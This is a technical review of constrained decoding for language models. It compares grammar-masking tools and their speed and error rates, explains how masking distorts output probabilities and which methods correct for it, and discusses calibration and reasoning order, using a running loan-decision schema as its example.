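*XGrammar* (2024) separates the tokens whose validity depends on the stack from those whose validity doesn't. After a name in the guarantor form, for example, a comma is always valid and `maybe` is always invalid, however many objects are open. XGrammar computes these answers in advance and caches them. While the model is running, it only has to check tokens like `}}`, which close the current object and continue into whatever surrounds it.

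For general JSON and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, only 1,134 tokens depended on the stack. XGrammar then reduces that number by checking what can come after the current rule. A guarantor object is never inside a list, so `}]`, a token that closes an object and then a list, can't be valid at any depth. Such checks left 120 tokens to test while the model is running.

XGrammar also does much of the remaining work while the model is running. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), while the grammar software runs on the computer's ordinary processor (CPU), which would otherwise be waiting. The CPU can prepare the next mask while the GPU calculates the next scores, and they only need to synchronize when the software applies the mask. If the mask is ready before the scores, it adds almost no time. The software can also compile a schema while the model processes the prompt.

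The drawback is that XGrammar can be slow to prepare. Moskal and colleagues, who developed a rival tool, found that preparation often took seconds and sometimes minutes. Half of XGrammar's masks then took under 8 microseconds each, but those that didn't suit its cache could take tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

### llguidance and masks on demand

Moskal and colleagues built llguidance at Microsoft Research between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI had switched its Structured Outputs feature to llguidance by May 2025. It does almost no preparation for a particular schema and computes each mask on demand during generation. To do this quickly enough, it avoids checking most of the vocabulary.

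The software stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. In the ten-token example, `de` and `deny` share a branch, as do `ny` and `ny"`, and `re` and `rove`. At state 0, the software tries "n", finds that no decision starts with it, and drops both tokens on that branch after one test. On the "d" branch, it reads "de", adds `de` to the mask, continues through "n" and "y", and adds `deny`. With a real vocabulary, a single failed character can rule out thousands of tokens.

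llguidance also divides the reading between two programs. A fast one, called a lexer, recognizes simple units such as numbers, strings and braces. A slower one, called a parser, keeps track of how those units nest. Most tokens stay within a single unit, so only 0.1% to 1% of the checks involve the parser.

Free text is harder because nearly every token is allowed inside a string in `reasons`, so the software can drop few branches and would have to walk almost the whole tree. llguidance therefore prepares a few large groups of tokens that are safe inside any ordinary JSON string, such as all those with up to ten plain characters. If the schema allows everything in a group, the software adds the whole group to the allowed tokens at once.

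Moskal and colleagues counted about two million masks from a set of test schemas. Just under 45% of the masks allowed at most 2% of the vocabulary, and these took 28 microseconds each on average. Another 54% allowed more than 85% of the vocabulary and could use the prepared groups, which brought them to 61 microseconds. The remaining 1.6% took 24% of the total time. The slowest kind of mask averaged 1.6 milliseconds. A comment in the current llguidance code still advises developers to compute masks in the background because a mask may take over a millisecond.

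### Tools that change during a run

The lender has one schema and can prepare it once. An agent, a model that carries out a task by calling other software, may have hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, and the set of tools can change between requests. It may also switch between ordinary text and tool calls. The software can't select the schema to enforce until the model has named the tool.

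*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems. While the model writes freely, the software watches for the markers that open a tool call. If the model opens a call to a credit-check tool, for example, the software enforces the schema for that tool's inputs until the call is complete, then goes back to watching.

XGrammar-2 saves pieces of schemas instead of whole schemas, so that it can reuse them across requests with different tools. Its developers simulated 100 requests, each with a random selection from 1,908 tools. No two requests had the same set, so a saved whole schema could never be reused. But many tools share parts, such as a field for a date or a list of names. XGrammar-2 could reuse about 80% of the pieces with 100 tools per request, and about 96% with 500.

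XGrammar-2 also waits to build most masks until the model reaches a state that needs them. On a large set of real schemas, this cut the average preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds, but it raised the time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds because the work now happened during generation. Reusing pieces reduced the time per mask to 334 microseconds. The biggest improvement came from handling length limits differently. If the lender allows up to 500 characters in each reason, a simple machine needs a separate state for each character count. XGrammar-2 treats most of those states as one and keeps a counter, which cut preparation to 5.4 milliseconds and the time per mask to 126 microseconds.

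### How long it takes

Li, Dong and colleagues' parser stack classification (PSC) does more work in advance than any of these tools. Before the model runs, PSC works out exactly which stacks would allow each token and combines the results into one small machine that reads the stack. At each step, the software reads the stack once to get the complete mask. The method only works for grammars in which each text has a single possible reading at every point, but most JSON schemas meet this condition.

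The tests below measured the mask software separately from the model. Koo and colleagues ran the test with Gemma's vocabulary, Moskal and colleagues the one with about two million masks, XGrammar-2's developers the one with tool calls, and PSC's developers the one with 1,000 schemas.

| Test | Processor | Tool | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON object, Gemma vocabulary | One workstation | Outlines 0.0.34 | Tens of seconds | Tens of µs |
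| | | Koo and colleagues' system | A few ms | A few µs |
| About two million masks from JSON schemas | Not specified | llguidance | 2 ms | 50 µs |
| Tool calls in two formats | AMD EPYC 9654, one thread | XGrammar 0.1.19 | Over 1,000 ms | Low |
| | | XGrammar-2 | About 10 ms | About 13 µs in one format |
| | | llguidance 1.2.0 | Not given | About 250 µs in one format, over 1,000 µs in the other |
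| 1,000 JSON schemas, Llama 3 vocabulary | Intel Xeon Gold 6348, one thread | XGrammar | Not given | 26,258 µs |
| | | llguidance | Not given | 73 µs |
| | | PSC | 28 seconds | 2.3 µs |

In each test, the developers' own tool performed best, and the results don't agree. XGrammar looks fast on tool calls and extremely slow on the 1,000 schemas, probably partly because an average hides a few very slow masks. PSC's developers also used a shared script to make the tools' grammars, which may not have suited XGrammar. llguidance is much slower on tool calls than on plain schemas. A lender choosing a tool should time it on the lender's own schema.

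Slow masks matter more when a server batches requests, because all the requests in a batch generate their next token at the same time. Suppose a server is processing 100 loan applications in one batch, the model takes 16 milliseconds per token, and one CPU thread computes the masks. If each mask takes 50 microseconds, all 100 take 5 milliseconds and are ready before the model finishes. But if a single mask takes 26 milliseconds, all 100 applications wait for it.

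*Inference for Reasoning Models* measured the effect on a complete system by comparing two eight-billion-parameter models with and without a JSON constraint. It used version 0.23 of vLLM, a common program for running models, and repeated each test five times. The constraint slowed the models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, less than the preregistered prediction that it would at least halve the speed for batches of eight or more. XGrammar-2's developers found a gap of no more than 6% in their function-calling test on an Nvidia RTX 5090. Complicated grammars still slow models down more. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) cut delays by a factor of up to 75 by shrinking the set of tokens the software has to search. The hardest grammars then took about 1.2 to 2 times as long as unconstrained writing.

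Speed is a minor concern for the lender compared with whether the masks are correct. Even PSC's 28 seconds of preparation, spread over ten thousand applications, adds less than 3 milliseconds to each.

### When the mask is wrong

In *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, Picard looked for errors in the masks themselves by comparing XGrammar, llguidance and dotjson on 5,047 schemas. Picard's own company, .txt, makes dotjson. Whenever the three tools disagreed about a token, the test accepted it, completed the record and ran a validator. The tools that had blocked the token were wrong if the record was valid, and those that had allowed it were wrong if the record was invalid. For instance, allowing a slash after "2026" in a date field leads to "2026/05/26", which breaks the required format.

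| Tool | Valid tokens blocked | Invalid tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |

The perfect score for dotjson deserves some suspicion because the company that makes it ran the test and decided which disagreements to count as deliberate design choices. It excluded over three million of these for each tool, including its own. The method also can't detect an error that all three tools make. The error totals are large but make up a small share of the answers tested. The test covered 431,966 positions with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which makes some 65 billion yes-or-no answers, and llguidance wrongly blocked a token in about 0.002% of them.

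But blocking one token can change the output a lot if the model was likely to choose it. In the ten-token example, suppose a bug blocks `deny` and leaves `de` available. The model can still write "deny" in two pieces, so the schema appears to work. With the same scores as before, though, the probability of `app` rises from 21% to 51%, and "approve" becomes the most likely decision.

Picard found some sign of this on a set of tool-calling tasks. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 78.2% right with no constraint, 75.8% with XGrammar, 75.3% with llguidance and 80.2% with dotjson. The differences are small, and Picard acknowledges that such accuracy tests are noisy. The results are still a good reason to compare constrained and unconstrained answers on a sample of real applications before trusting the records.

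### What the mask depends on

The CPU can prepare a mask while the GPU is still calculating the scores only because the mask doesn't depend on them. In Moskal and colleagues' pseudocode, the function that computes the mask takes one input, the parser, which contains the grammar and the text so far. The function also uses the list of tokens, but it has no access to the model's internal calculations or the loan application. So two applicants whose records match up to the decision field will get the same mask there, even if one has a steady income and the other has none.

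A more elaborate schema doesn't change this. The lender could write a grammar that blocks "approve" whenever `debt_ratio` is above 0.45, but the mask, like a validator, would check only the number in the record, not the payslips.

The lender can make some of the evidence part of the grammar. Koo and colleagues' system has a rule that forces the model to copy a passage from a given text word for word. With a rule like that, an `evidence` field could contain only words copied from the application, so someone checking the record could trust that the quotation is real. The mask still wouldn't ensure that the quotation supports the decision or influenced it.

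The mask is also why readers can learn little about the model from a record's field names. The schema requires `income_verified`, so the mask allows no other name at that point, and the field's presence doesn't show that the model thought about income.

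## How masking changes the model's probabilities

Masking can distort the probabilities of whole records so much that the most common valid answer is one the model would rarely have written without the mask.

### Two ways to keep only valid records

Let $y$ be a complete record, $y_{<t}$ the part of it before step $t$, and $p$ the model's own probabilities. If $c(y_{<t})$ is the set of allowed tokens at that step, their total probability is

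$$\alpha(y_{<t}) = \sum_{v \in c(y_{<t})} p(v \mid y_{<t})$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this total the feasible mass. Masking then renormalizes, which means that it divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by $\alpha$ so that they add up to 1. Over a whole valid record, this gives

$$q(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\alpha(y_{<t})} = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t \alpha(y_{<t})}$$

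The lender could instead let the model write freely, throw away every invalid record and keep the first valid one. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It produces the model's own distribution restricted to the set $L$ of valid records:

$$p(y \mid L) = \frac{p(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y' \in L} p(y')$$

Here $Z$ is the chance that one free attempt is valid. Rejection sampling divides the probability of every valid record by the same $Z$, so a record that was three times as likely as another stays three times as likely. Masking divides by a product that differs from record to record. Records gain most when they pass through points where the model would probably have written something invalid.

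### Deny or refer

Suppose the lender has a form for applications that it won't approve automatically, and the decision field allows only "deny" and "refer_to_officer". For one applicant, the model's first token is `deny` with probability 0.3, `refer` with probability 0.6, and something else with probability 0.1. After `deny`, the schema requires a closing quotation mark, which has probability 0.9. After `refer`, it requires `_to_officer` and the quotation mark, which together have probability 0.1.

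Without masking, the model produces "deny" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and "refer_to_officer" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The other 67% of its outputs are invalid.

| Output | Writing freely | Sampling until valid | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny | 27% | 82% | 33% |
| refer_to_officer | 6% | 18% | 67% |
| Anything invalid | 67% | 0% | 0% |

Masking removes "something else" at the first step and raises the probability of `refer` to 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. At the next step only one continuation is allowed, so the model's 90% chance of writing something else after `refer` has no effect on the outcome. At a temperature of zero, the masked model refers this applicant every time.

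Whether 82% for "deny" reflects the model's decision depends on what the model would have written after `refer`. If it would have written the closing quotation mark, "refer" is the same decision under a shorter name, and masking's 67% for referral is closer to the model's judgement than 18% is. If the lender renamed the allowed value to "refer" and the closing quotation mark then had probability 0.9, rejection sampling would also give 67% for referral. If the model would instead have written "refer_to_credit_bureau", an option the lender doesn't offer, masking has turned a different decision into a referral. Rejection sampling treats both cases as errors because it checks only whether the text fits the schema.

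### Distortion in real models

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* using Mixtral-8x7B. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings that start with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model chose 0 or 1 as its first digit about equally often, and after a 0 the only valid string was 00000, which does not end in 1 as instructed.

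*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grammar to show the effect without a prompt. The grammar accepts 17 strings. If the model chooses every digit at random, each valid string should appear one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

An example from programming is closer to the loan form because the wrong answer looks reasonable. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a model completing a function that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The model's first choice, with a probability of 57.44%, was `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has. Its second choice, at 19.21%, was the correct new name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gave only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does a different calculation.

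Masking raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%, making it the most likely answer. The mask allowed the token `matrix` because some valid names begin with it, and the model produced that token 60% of the time. Without the mask, the model would then have had a 99.59% chance of writing `rank`, but the mask forbade it, which left `power` as the main option.

Researchers usually measure such distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Reddy and colleagues show that each masked step adds $\log(1/\alpha)$ to the divergence from the model's own distribution, and they call the expected total a "projection tax". In the loan example, with natural logarithms, the total is 1.68. No method that always gives valid output can get below $\log(1/Z)$, which here is 1.11. So about two thirds of the total is unavoidable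 if the output must always be valid, and the rest comes from masking one step at a time.

### The no-harm theorem

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking can't lower expected accuracy under three conditions:

- The prompt and the expected output format are the same with and without masking.
- The reasoning that the model writes before its answer is the same.
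- The mask allows the right answer.

The proof is short. If $y^*$ is the right answer, its probability under masking is

$$q(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t \alpha(y^*_{<t})} \ge p(y^*)$$

because each $\alpha$ is at most 1. If the mask removes any token that had a chance of appearing on the way to the right answer, the probability goes up.

The theorem holds in the loan example whichever answer is right, because masking raises the chance of "deny" from 27% to 33% and the chance of referral from 6% to 67%. The same inequality applies to valid answers that are wrong, since removing invalid text raises the chance of every valid answer. If "deny" is right, referral gains far more than the right answer does.

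The theorem compares masking only with a single unconstrained attempt, and it counts an invalid output as a wrong answer. A lender with a validator would discard the invalid output and try again, which is rejection sampling. If "deny" is right, 18% of the records accepted this way would be wrong, compared with 67% under masking. Rejection sampling takes an average of $1/Z$ attempts, or about three here, which could be acceptable for a short field.

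A mask can block the right answer, and so fail the theorem's condition, even when the schema looks complete. Li, Li and Li tested StarCoder2, a programming model with seven billion parameters, on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, taking the highest-scoring token at each step. The model solved 56.67% of the problems without a mask and 52.05% with one meant to block only badly typed programs. A correct mask would have allowed every correct program, so they attribute the drop to the limits of the type checker. The theorem may also not apply when a mask bans some spellings of the right answer, as in Koo and colleagues' function-call example.

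The condition about reasoning is not met if the mask also covers the reasoning, as it does when the model fills in `reasons` before `decision`. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that masking can then help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning it leaves available. Based on their own experiments, they attribute most of the reported losses to differences in prompts and formats.

Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a test on 500 mathematics problems. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered six models' accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. Adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28 points, and one seven-billion-parameter model fell from 71.2% to 43.6%.

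These results don't contradict the theorem. The test scored only whether the answer was correct, so an unmasked model didn't lose marks for breaking the format. It could also work through the problem before answering, while the schema in Reddy and colleagues' worked example has room only for the final answer. The mask probably lowered accuracy largely by leaving the model no room to write out its reasoning.

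### The exact correction and why nobody can compute it

Masking would match rejection sampling if it took account of what is likely to happen after each token. Let $h$ be the chance that the record ends up valid if the model continues freely from a given point. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule, which it derives from Bayes' theorem:

$$p(v \mid y_{<t}, L) = p(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{h(y_{<t}v)}{h(y_{<t})}$$

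In the loan example, $h$ is 0.9 after `deny`, 0.1 after `refer` and 0.33 at the start, so the corrected probability of `deny` is 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.33, or 82%. Park and colleagues call $h$ "expected future grammaticality". They point out that ordinary masking in effect sets $h$ to 1 wherever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is.

For most schemas, computing $h$ exactly would mean running the model on every possible continuation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the problem to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a fast process propose tokens for the main model to verify. The methods below estimate $h$, correct for it afterwards, or try to reduce its effect.

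### Learning from earlier attempts

Park and colleagues coined the term grammar-aligned decoding for the goal of sampling from the restricted distribution while always producing valid output. Their algorithm, ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), starts out as ordinary masking. After each complete record, it lowers its estimate of $h$ for the tokens that led to masked continuations, based on how much probability the mask removed.

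Suppose ASAp's first record for the loan applicant is "refer_to_officer". Generating it reveals that only a tenth of the probability after `refer` was valid, so ASAp now counts `refer` as 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 instead of 0.6. It hasn't generated `deny` yet, so that still counts as 0.3. On the next attempt, "deny" has a probability of 83%, which settles at the correct 82% once ASAp has generated both values.

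Two attempts are enough here because there are only two valid outputs. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates become exact with enough samples, and on code generation and sentence parsing the outputs often became more likely under the model's own distribution. But ASAp can discount invalid continuations only after encountering them. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that when there are very many invalid continuations, ASAp performs much like rejection sampling. ASAp also starts again with each new prompt, so its estimates from one loan application don't help with the next.

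Özgü and colleagues tried to avoid that repeated work with a small add-on called SHIM. They let the model write 1,000 outputs freely for each grammar and recorded which were valid. They then trained a simple predictor to estimate $h$ from the candidate token and the masking software's position in the grammar. SHIM uses the estimate to adjust only the probabilities of the allowed tokens, so the output is still always valid.

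On formulas about binary numbers and on database queries, SHIM's best versions took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, and their KL divergence from the restricted distribution was 4 to 5 times lower. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking. SHIM's divergence was about 10 times lower than ASAp's, which implies that on average ASAp did worse than masking alone. ASAp is exact in the limit, but that is of little use to a lender who can make only a few attempts.

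SHIM has a weakness when used for decisions about individual people. Its predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it would learn how often the model goes wrong after `refer` in general. SHIM would apply the same discount even if one applicant's circumstances made the model likely to write "refer_to_officer".

### Several copies at once

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, run several copies of the output side by side. The method repeats three steps:

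1. Extend each copy by one masked token.
2. Multiply the copy's weight by the feasible mass at that step.
3. Draw a new set of copies in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and others disappear.

With ten copies of the loan decision, about seven would start with `refer` and three with `deny`. Each `refer` copy has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and each `deny` copy has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The three `deny` copies make up 79% of the total weight, close to the correct 82%. Using more copies would bring the figure closer to 82% on average.

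Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten copies on several tasks. On database queries, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.9% with masking and 59.7% after they weighted the finished outputs. When the model had to write a formal description of a goal, weighting alone made no significant difference. Weighting never lowered accuracy, but the gains were modest. They suggest that masking may distort the model's probabilities less on these tasks than in ordinary prose.

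Most of the improvement came from checks that are too slow for a mask, such as whether a column belongs to the table in the query. With those checks and all three steps, the score on database queries rose to 62.0%. The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also had to generate ten outputs for each answer.

### Going back

AdapTrack lets the software undo an earlier choice when the mask blocks most of what the model would have written next. In the PyTorch example, the mask forbids `rank` after `matrix_`, so the software recalculates the probability of starting with `matrix`, which drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55 / 60.46, a little under 1%, and otherwise goes back and picks a different first token.

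For the loan applicant, the probability of `refer` falls from 67% to 17% once the software accounts for what follows it. AdapTrack keeps `refer` a quarter of the time and otherwise switches to `deny`. It makes a similar but much smaller adjustment after `deny`. The probabilities of all the paths that end in "deny" add up to exactly 82%.

Li, Li and Li built a test around functions that had moved to longer names in a new version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The results for two models show how much the benefit depends on the task:

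| Model and task | No mask | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, artificial test with renamed functions | 5.97% | 10.98% | 50.60% |
| StarCoder2 7B, real code that uses the same functions | 15.90% | 29.80% | 41.40% |

The models had learned the old names, so masking kept leading them into dead ends. The effect was much smaller on ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of these problems, the largest gain was from 64.15% with masking to 69.18%. A lender should expect a benefit mainly when the allowed values begin the same way as other answers the model is more likely to write.

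### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues keep the same masking but have the model write an unconstrained draft first. The model then writes the structured record under the mask, with the draft in its context. If it has already written in the draft that the application should go to a loan officer, `_to_officer` becomes a much more likely continuation, and the mask removes less probability.

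In the paper's tests, this draft-conditioned decoding raised average accuracy across six models and four datasets from 32.9% with masking to 43.5%. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.24% to 39.04% for a one-billion-parameter model and from 86.43% to 95.15% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The method requires an extra draft for each answer, though a smaller model can do the final formatting.

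The draft also gives the model room to work out the answer, so these gains don't show how much the distortion alone had reduced accuracy. Draft-conditioned decoding produces a new distribution that depends on the draft and isn't meant to match the restricted distribution in the table above. If the draft reaches the wrong decision, the record will most likely repeat it.

All these methods make a decision slower or more expensive. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves the extra work to training, using reinforcement learning to reward a model for good complete answers while it writes under a mask. Before adopting any of them, the lender can compare masking with free writing plus retries on a sample of applications. If both produce each decision at about the same rate, the distortion is too small to justify special software. A small distortion is likely when each allowed value is a single token and the model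 almost always closes the quotation mark after it.

### What the probability in a decision field means

A lender that runs its own model can read the probability of each value as the model fills in `decision`. After masking, a figure such as "refer_to_officer: 67%" is only that value's share among the allowed options, so it can't be treated as confidence that any of the options is right. If the original probabilities had been 0.03 for `deny`, 0.06 for `refer_to_officer` and 0.91 for everything else, the masked figures would still be 33% and 67%.

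The figure also depends on everything already in the record. Once the model has written "debt ratio too high" under `reasons`, it may give "deny" a share of 99%. That figure doesn't reflect the chance that the model would write different reasons and reach a different decision on another run.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that the allowed options' total probability before masking mostly reflects whether the model has understood how to answer. They had expected that it might express general uncertainty. A total of only 0.09 for `deny` and `refer` may therefore not mean that neither was suitable. In the study, models had to reply to multiple-choice questions with a single letter. With one prompt, the four letters had an average total of 0.99 in models trained to follow instructions and 0.24 in base models, which lack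 that training. With a different prompt for the same questions, the averages were 0.36 and 0.59. The questions were no harder, so the change can't have come from doubt about the answers.

Müller and colleagues also checked calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. They compared three versions of the letter probabilities:

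- Without structured decoding, the raw probabilities gave misleading calibration because they mixed confidence with understanding of the format.
- Without structured decoding, but with each letter's probability divided by the total for all four, they gave meaningful estimates. For one Mistral base model, calibration improved significantly.
- With structured decoding, the software made the same division automatically.

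For a one-letter answer, the last two calculations are the same, so structured decoding shouldn't improve calibration beyond what the division achieves. In practice, it helped recover missing answers. The software reported only the 20 most likely tokens, and for one Qwen3 reasoning model, none of the four letters was among them in 6,242 of 25,316 cases. With structured decoding and a higher limit on the length of the reasoning, the number of such cases fell to 58.

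Many instruction-trained models also remained overconfident under structured decoding. They put nearly all their probability on one letter whether or not it was right, so the probability was useless for picking out doubtful cases. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed the same pattern, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more and were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so a lender would need to repeat the test on a current one.

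Agreement between repeated answers was the only measure that worked well. Müller and colleagues had each model answer a question ten times at length, extracted the conclusion from each answer, and used the share that agreed as the confidence. The lender could do the same with loan applications, but the ten answers should be free text, because masked answers would reproduce the masked distribution, with about seven referrals out of ten in the example above.

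A lender might also have the model fill in a `confidence` field. The model writes that number as text, and it need not match the token probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state their confidence in JSON. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, whereas Müller and colleagues found no such link for instruction-trained models that had written long scientific answers.

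Stated confidence was least reliable on hard questions. In one test, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true chance was 9.6%.

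## Where the model reasons before it fills the form

When a mask covers everything the model writes, the model can only reason inside the record. The lender can also let it reason before the record starts. That gives five possible arrangements:

1. Decision first. The record opens with `"decision": "deny"`, and the model fills in `reasons` afterwards.
2. Reasons first. The model writes the income check, the debt ratio and `reasons`, then the decision. The loan schema lists its fields in this order.
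3. Two calls. The model assesses the application in free text, and a second call turns the assessment into a record.
4. One call with a switch. The model starts in free text, and the software turns the mask on for the record at the end.
5. Hidden thinking. The model writes a long working text that the loan officer may never see, followed by the record.

Moving the reasoning out of the record often makes weaker models more accurate, but the `reasons` field may then no longer contain the reasoning that led to the decision.

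### Why reasons after the decision come too late

Let $x$ be the application, $d$ the decision and $r$ the written reasons. A model that writes from left to right produces the two orders with these probabilities:

$$\text{decision first:}\quad P(d \mid x)\, P(r \mid x, d)$$

$$\text{reasons first:}\quad P(r \mid x)\, P(d \mid x, r)$$

When the form puts the decision before the reasons, the probability of "deny" depends only on the application. The written reasons may still describe the decision accurately, but they can't have influenced it.

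Suppose the model gives one applicant a 60% chance of "deny" and a 40% chance of "refer". The software draws one of the two using those probabilities, and the model then writes reasons for the outcome drawn. Either set of reasons could convince a loan officer, but neither would show how likely the other outcome had been.

When the model writes its reasons before its decision, the reasons can affect the decision, but they don't have to. The model may already be so likely to choose denial that it writes reasons to match, and only an intervention test can show whether the reasons affected the decision.

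A developer can end up with the answer before the reasoning by accident. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a word puzzle in JSON mode. Every response put the answer before the reason, so the model answered without working anything out first. JSON mode doesn't fix the order of the fields, though a full schema can. Even then, a database may rearrange the fields when it stores them, because JSON objects are unordered. A lender that wants to show later whether the reason came before the answer should keep the raw text.

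### What a model can't do in one token

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to let a model reason before it answers. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential calculations before producing each token. If the mask allows only "approve" or "deny", the model must solve the whole problem within that limit. The paper proves that it can then solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can handle.

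This class probably doesn't include the problem of deciding whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point to another. If each person can have several guarantors, a lender would face this problem when checking whether any chain of guarantors starting from an applicant leads back to that applicant.

The limit disappears if the model can write down intermediate steps. For any procedure that a computer can carry out in $t$ simple steps, there is a language model that can follow it by writing about $t$ tokens. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar. If $G$ is the original grammar for the answer and $R$ is a stretch of reasoning, the new grammar is

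$$G_a \to R\,G$$

The output can start with reasoning, but it must still end with a valid answer.

The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NL, which is widely believed but unproven. It also concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't predict how often a real model will get a three-page loan application wrong. It is an argument against a record that contains only a decision or puts the decision first, but not against one that puts the reasons first, because a `reasons` field with no length limit can serve as $R$.

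### Turning the mask on partway through

CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues built on this theory, has the model put `<<` and `>>` around the parts that need a strict format. The mask applies only between these markers, and the model writes freely elsewhere. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle. With the mask on throughout, it wrote a valid formula that gave the wrong price. With no mask, it reasoned first but ended with a formula that broke the grammar. With CRANE, the formula was valid and correct. On two sets of symbolic reasoning problems, CRANE beat the other methods by up to 10 percentage points.

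CRANE depends on the model writing the markers in the right places. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method, In-Writing, which switches only once. The model writes without a mask until it produces a trigger, which can be an opening brace or the end-of-sequence token. The software then turns the mask on, and the model writes the record.

An opening brace is a risky trigger because the reasoning may contain one, such as in a formula, and the mask would cut the reasoning short. Using only the end-of-sequence token as the trigger avoids this. The software waits until the model would have stopped, then has it add the record.

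The In-Writing tests used three sets of problems that come up throughout this research. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Last Letter asks for the last letters of four names, joined together. Shuffled Objects asks who ends up with what after a series of swaps. These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Problems | Free text | Reasons first in JSON, with a mask | Two calls | In-Writing |
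|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.2% | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| Last Letter | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | 1.0% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |

The free-text scores are low partly because the scoring looked for a set phrase such as "answer is:" and gave no credit for correct answers that were worded differently. The two-call method started from the same free text but used a larger model to pick out the answer. The JSON scores are also hard to interpret, because the prompt asked for prose while the mask forced the model to write in a format the prompt hadn't described.

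One of the paper's examples shows what the lender could miss by keeping only the record. Five dancers swap partners several times, and the model has to work out who Bob ends up with. After the second swap, the model's text gives Bob and Eve the wrong partners. By the end, it has both Claire and Bob dancing with Helga. Helga is the right answer for Bob, so the record, `{"final_answer": "A"}`, is correct and contains no sign of the mistakes in the reasoning.

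### The first finding and the reply

Tam and colleagues started the dispute over accuracy in 2024. They tested five models on the three sets of problems, with nine variations of the prompt, comparing free text, two calls, JSON requested in the prompt, and JSON mode. They concluded that format restrictions weaken reasoning, and that stricter ones generally weaken it more. Two calls gave nearly the same accuracy as free text for most models.

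When the models had to choose from a list, however, such as picking one of 49 diseases for a patient, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. A loan decision is also a choice from a list, so these results may be more relevant to the lender than the puzzle results, at least when the application needs little calculation.

In November 2024, .txt, the company behind dotjson, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. It argued that Tam and colleagues had compared different prompts as well as different formats. One JSON prompt for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that described the form and included a worked example, then ran the same Llama model again. The model scored slightly higher with a mask than without one on all three sets: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on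 Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects.

Kurt also scored one batch of Tam and colleagues' recorded free-text answers in three ways. The share marked correct was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the original method, in which a Claude model extracted the answers, and 61% with a looser pattern. The answers were identical each time, so the scoring method can matter more than the format.

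Kurt's company sells structured output software, and his reply covered only one model. An independent rerun, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), confirmed his results for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4o-mini got 95.1% right in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. The format made little difference on the other two sets. Kurt was right that the original comparison was unfair, but a fairer one still found lower accuracy with an enforced schema in some cases.

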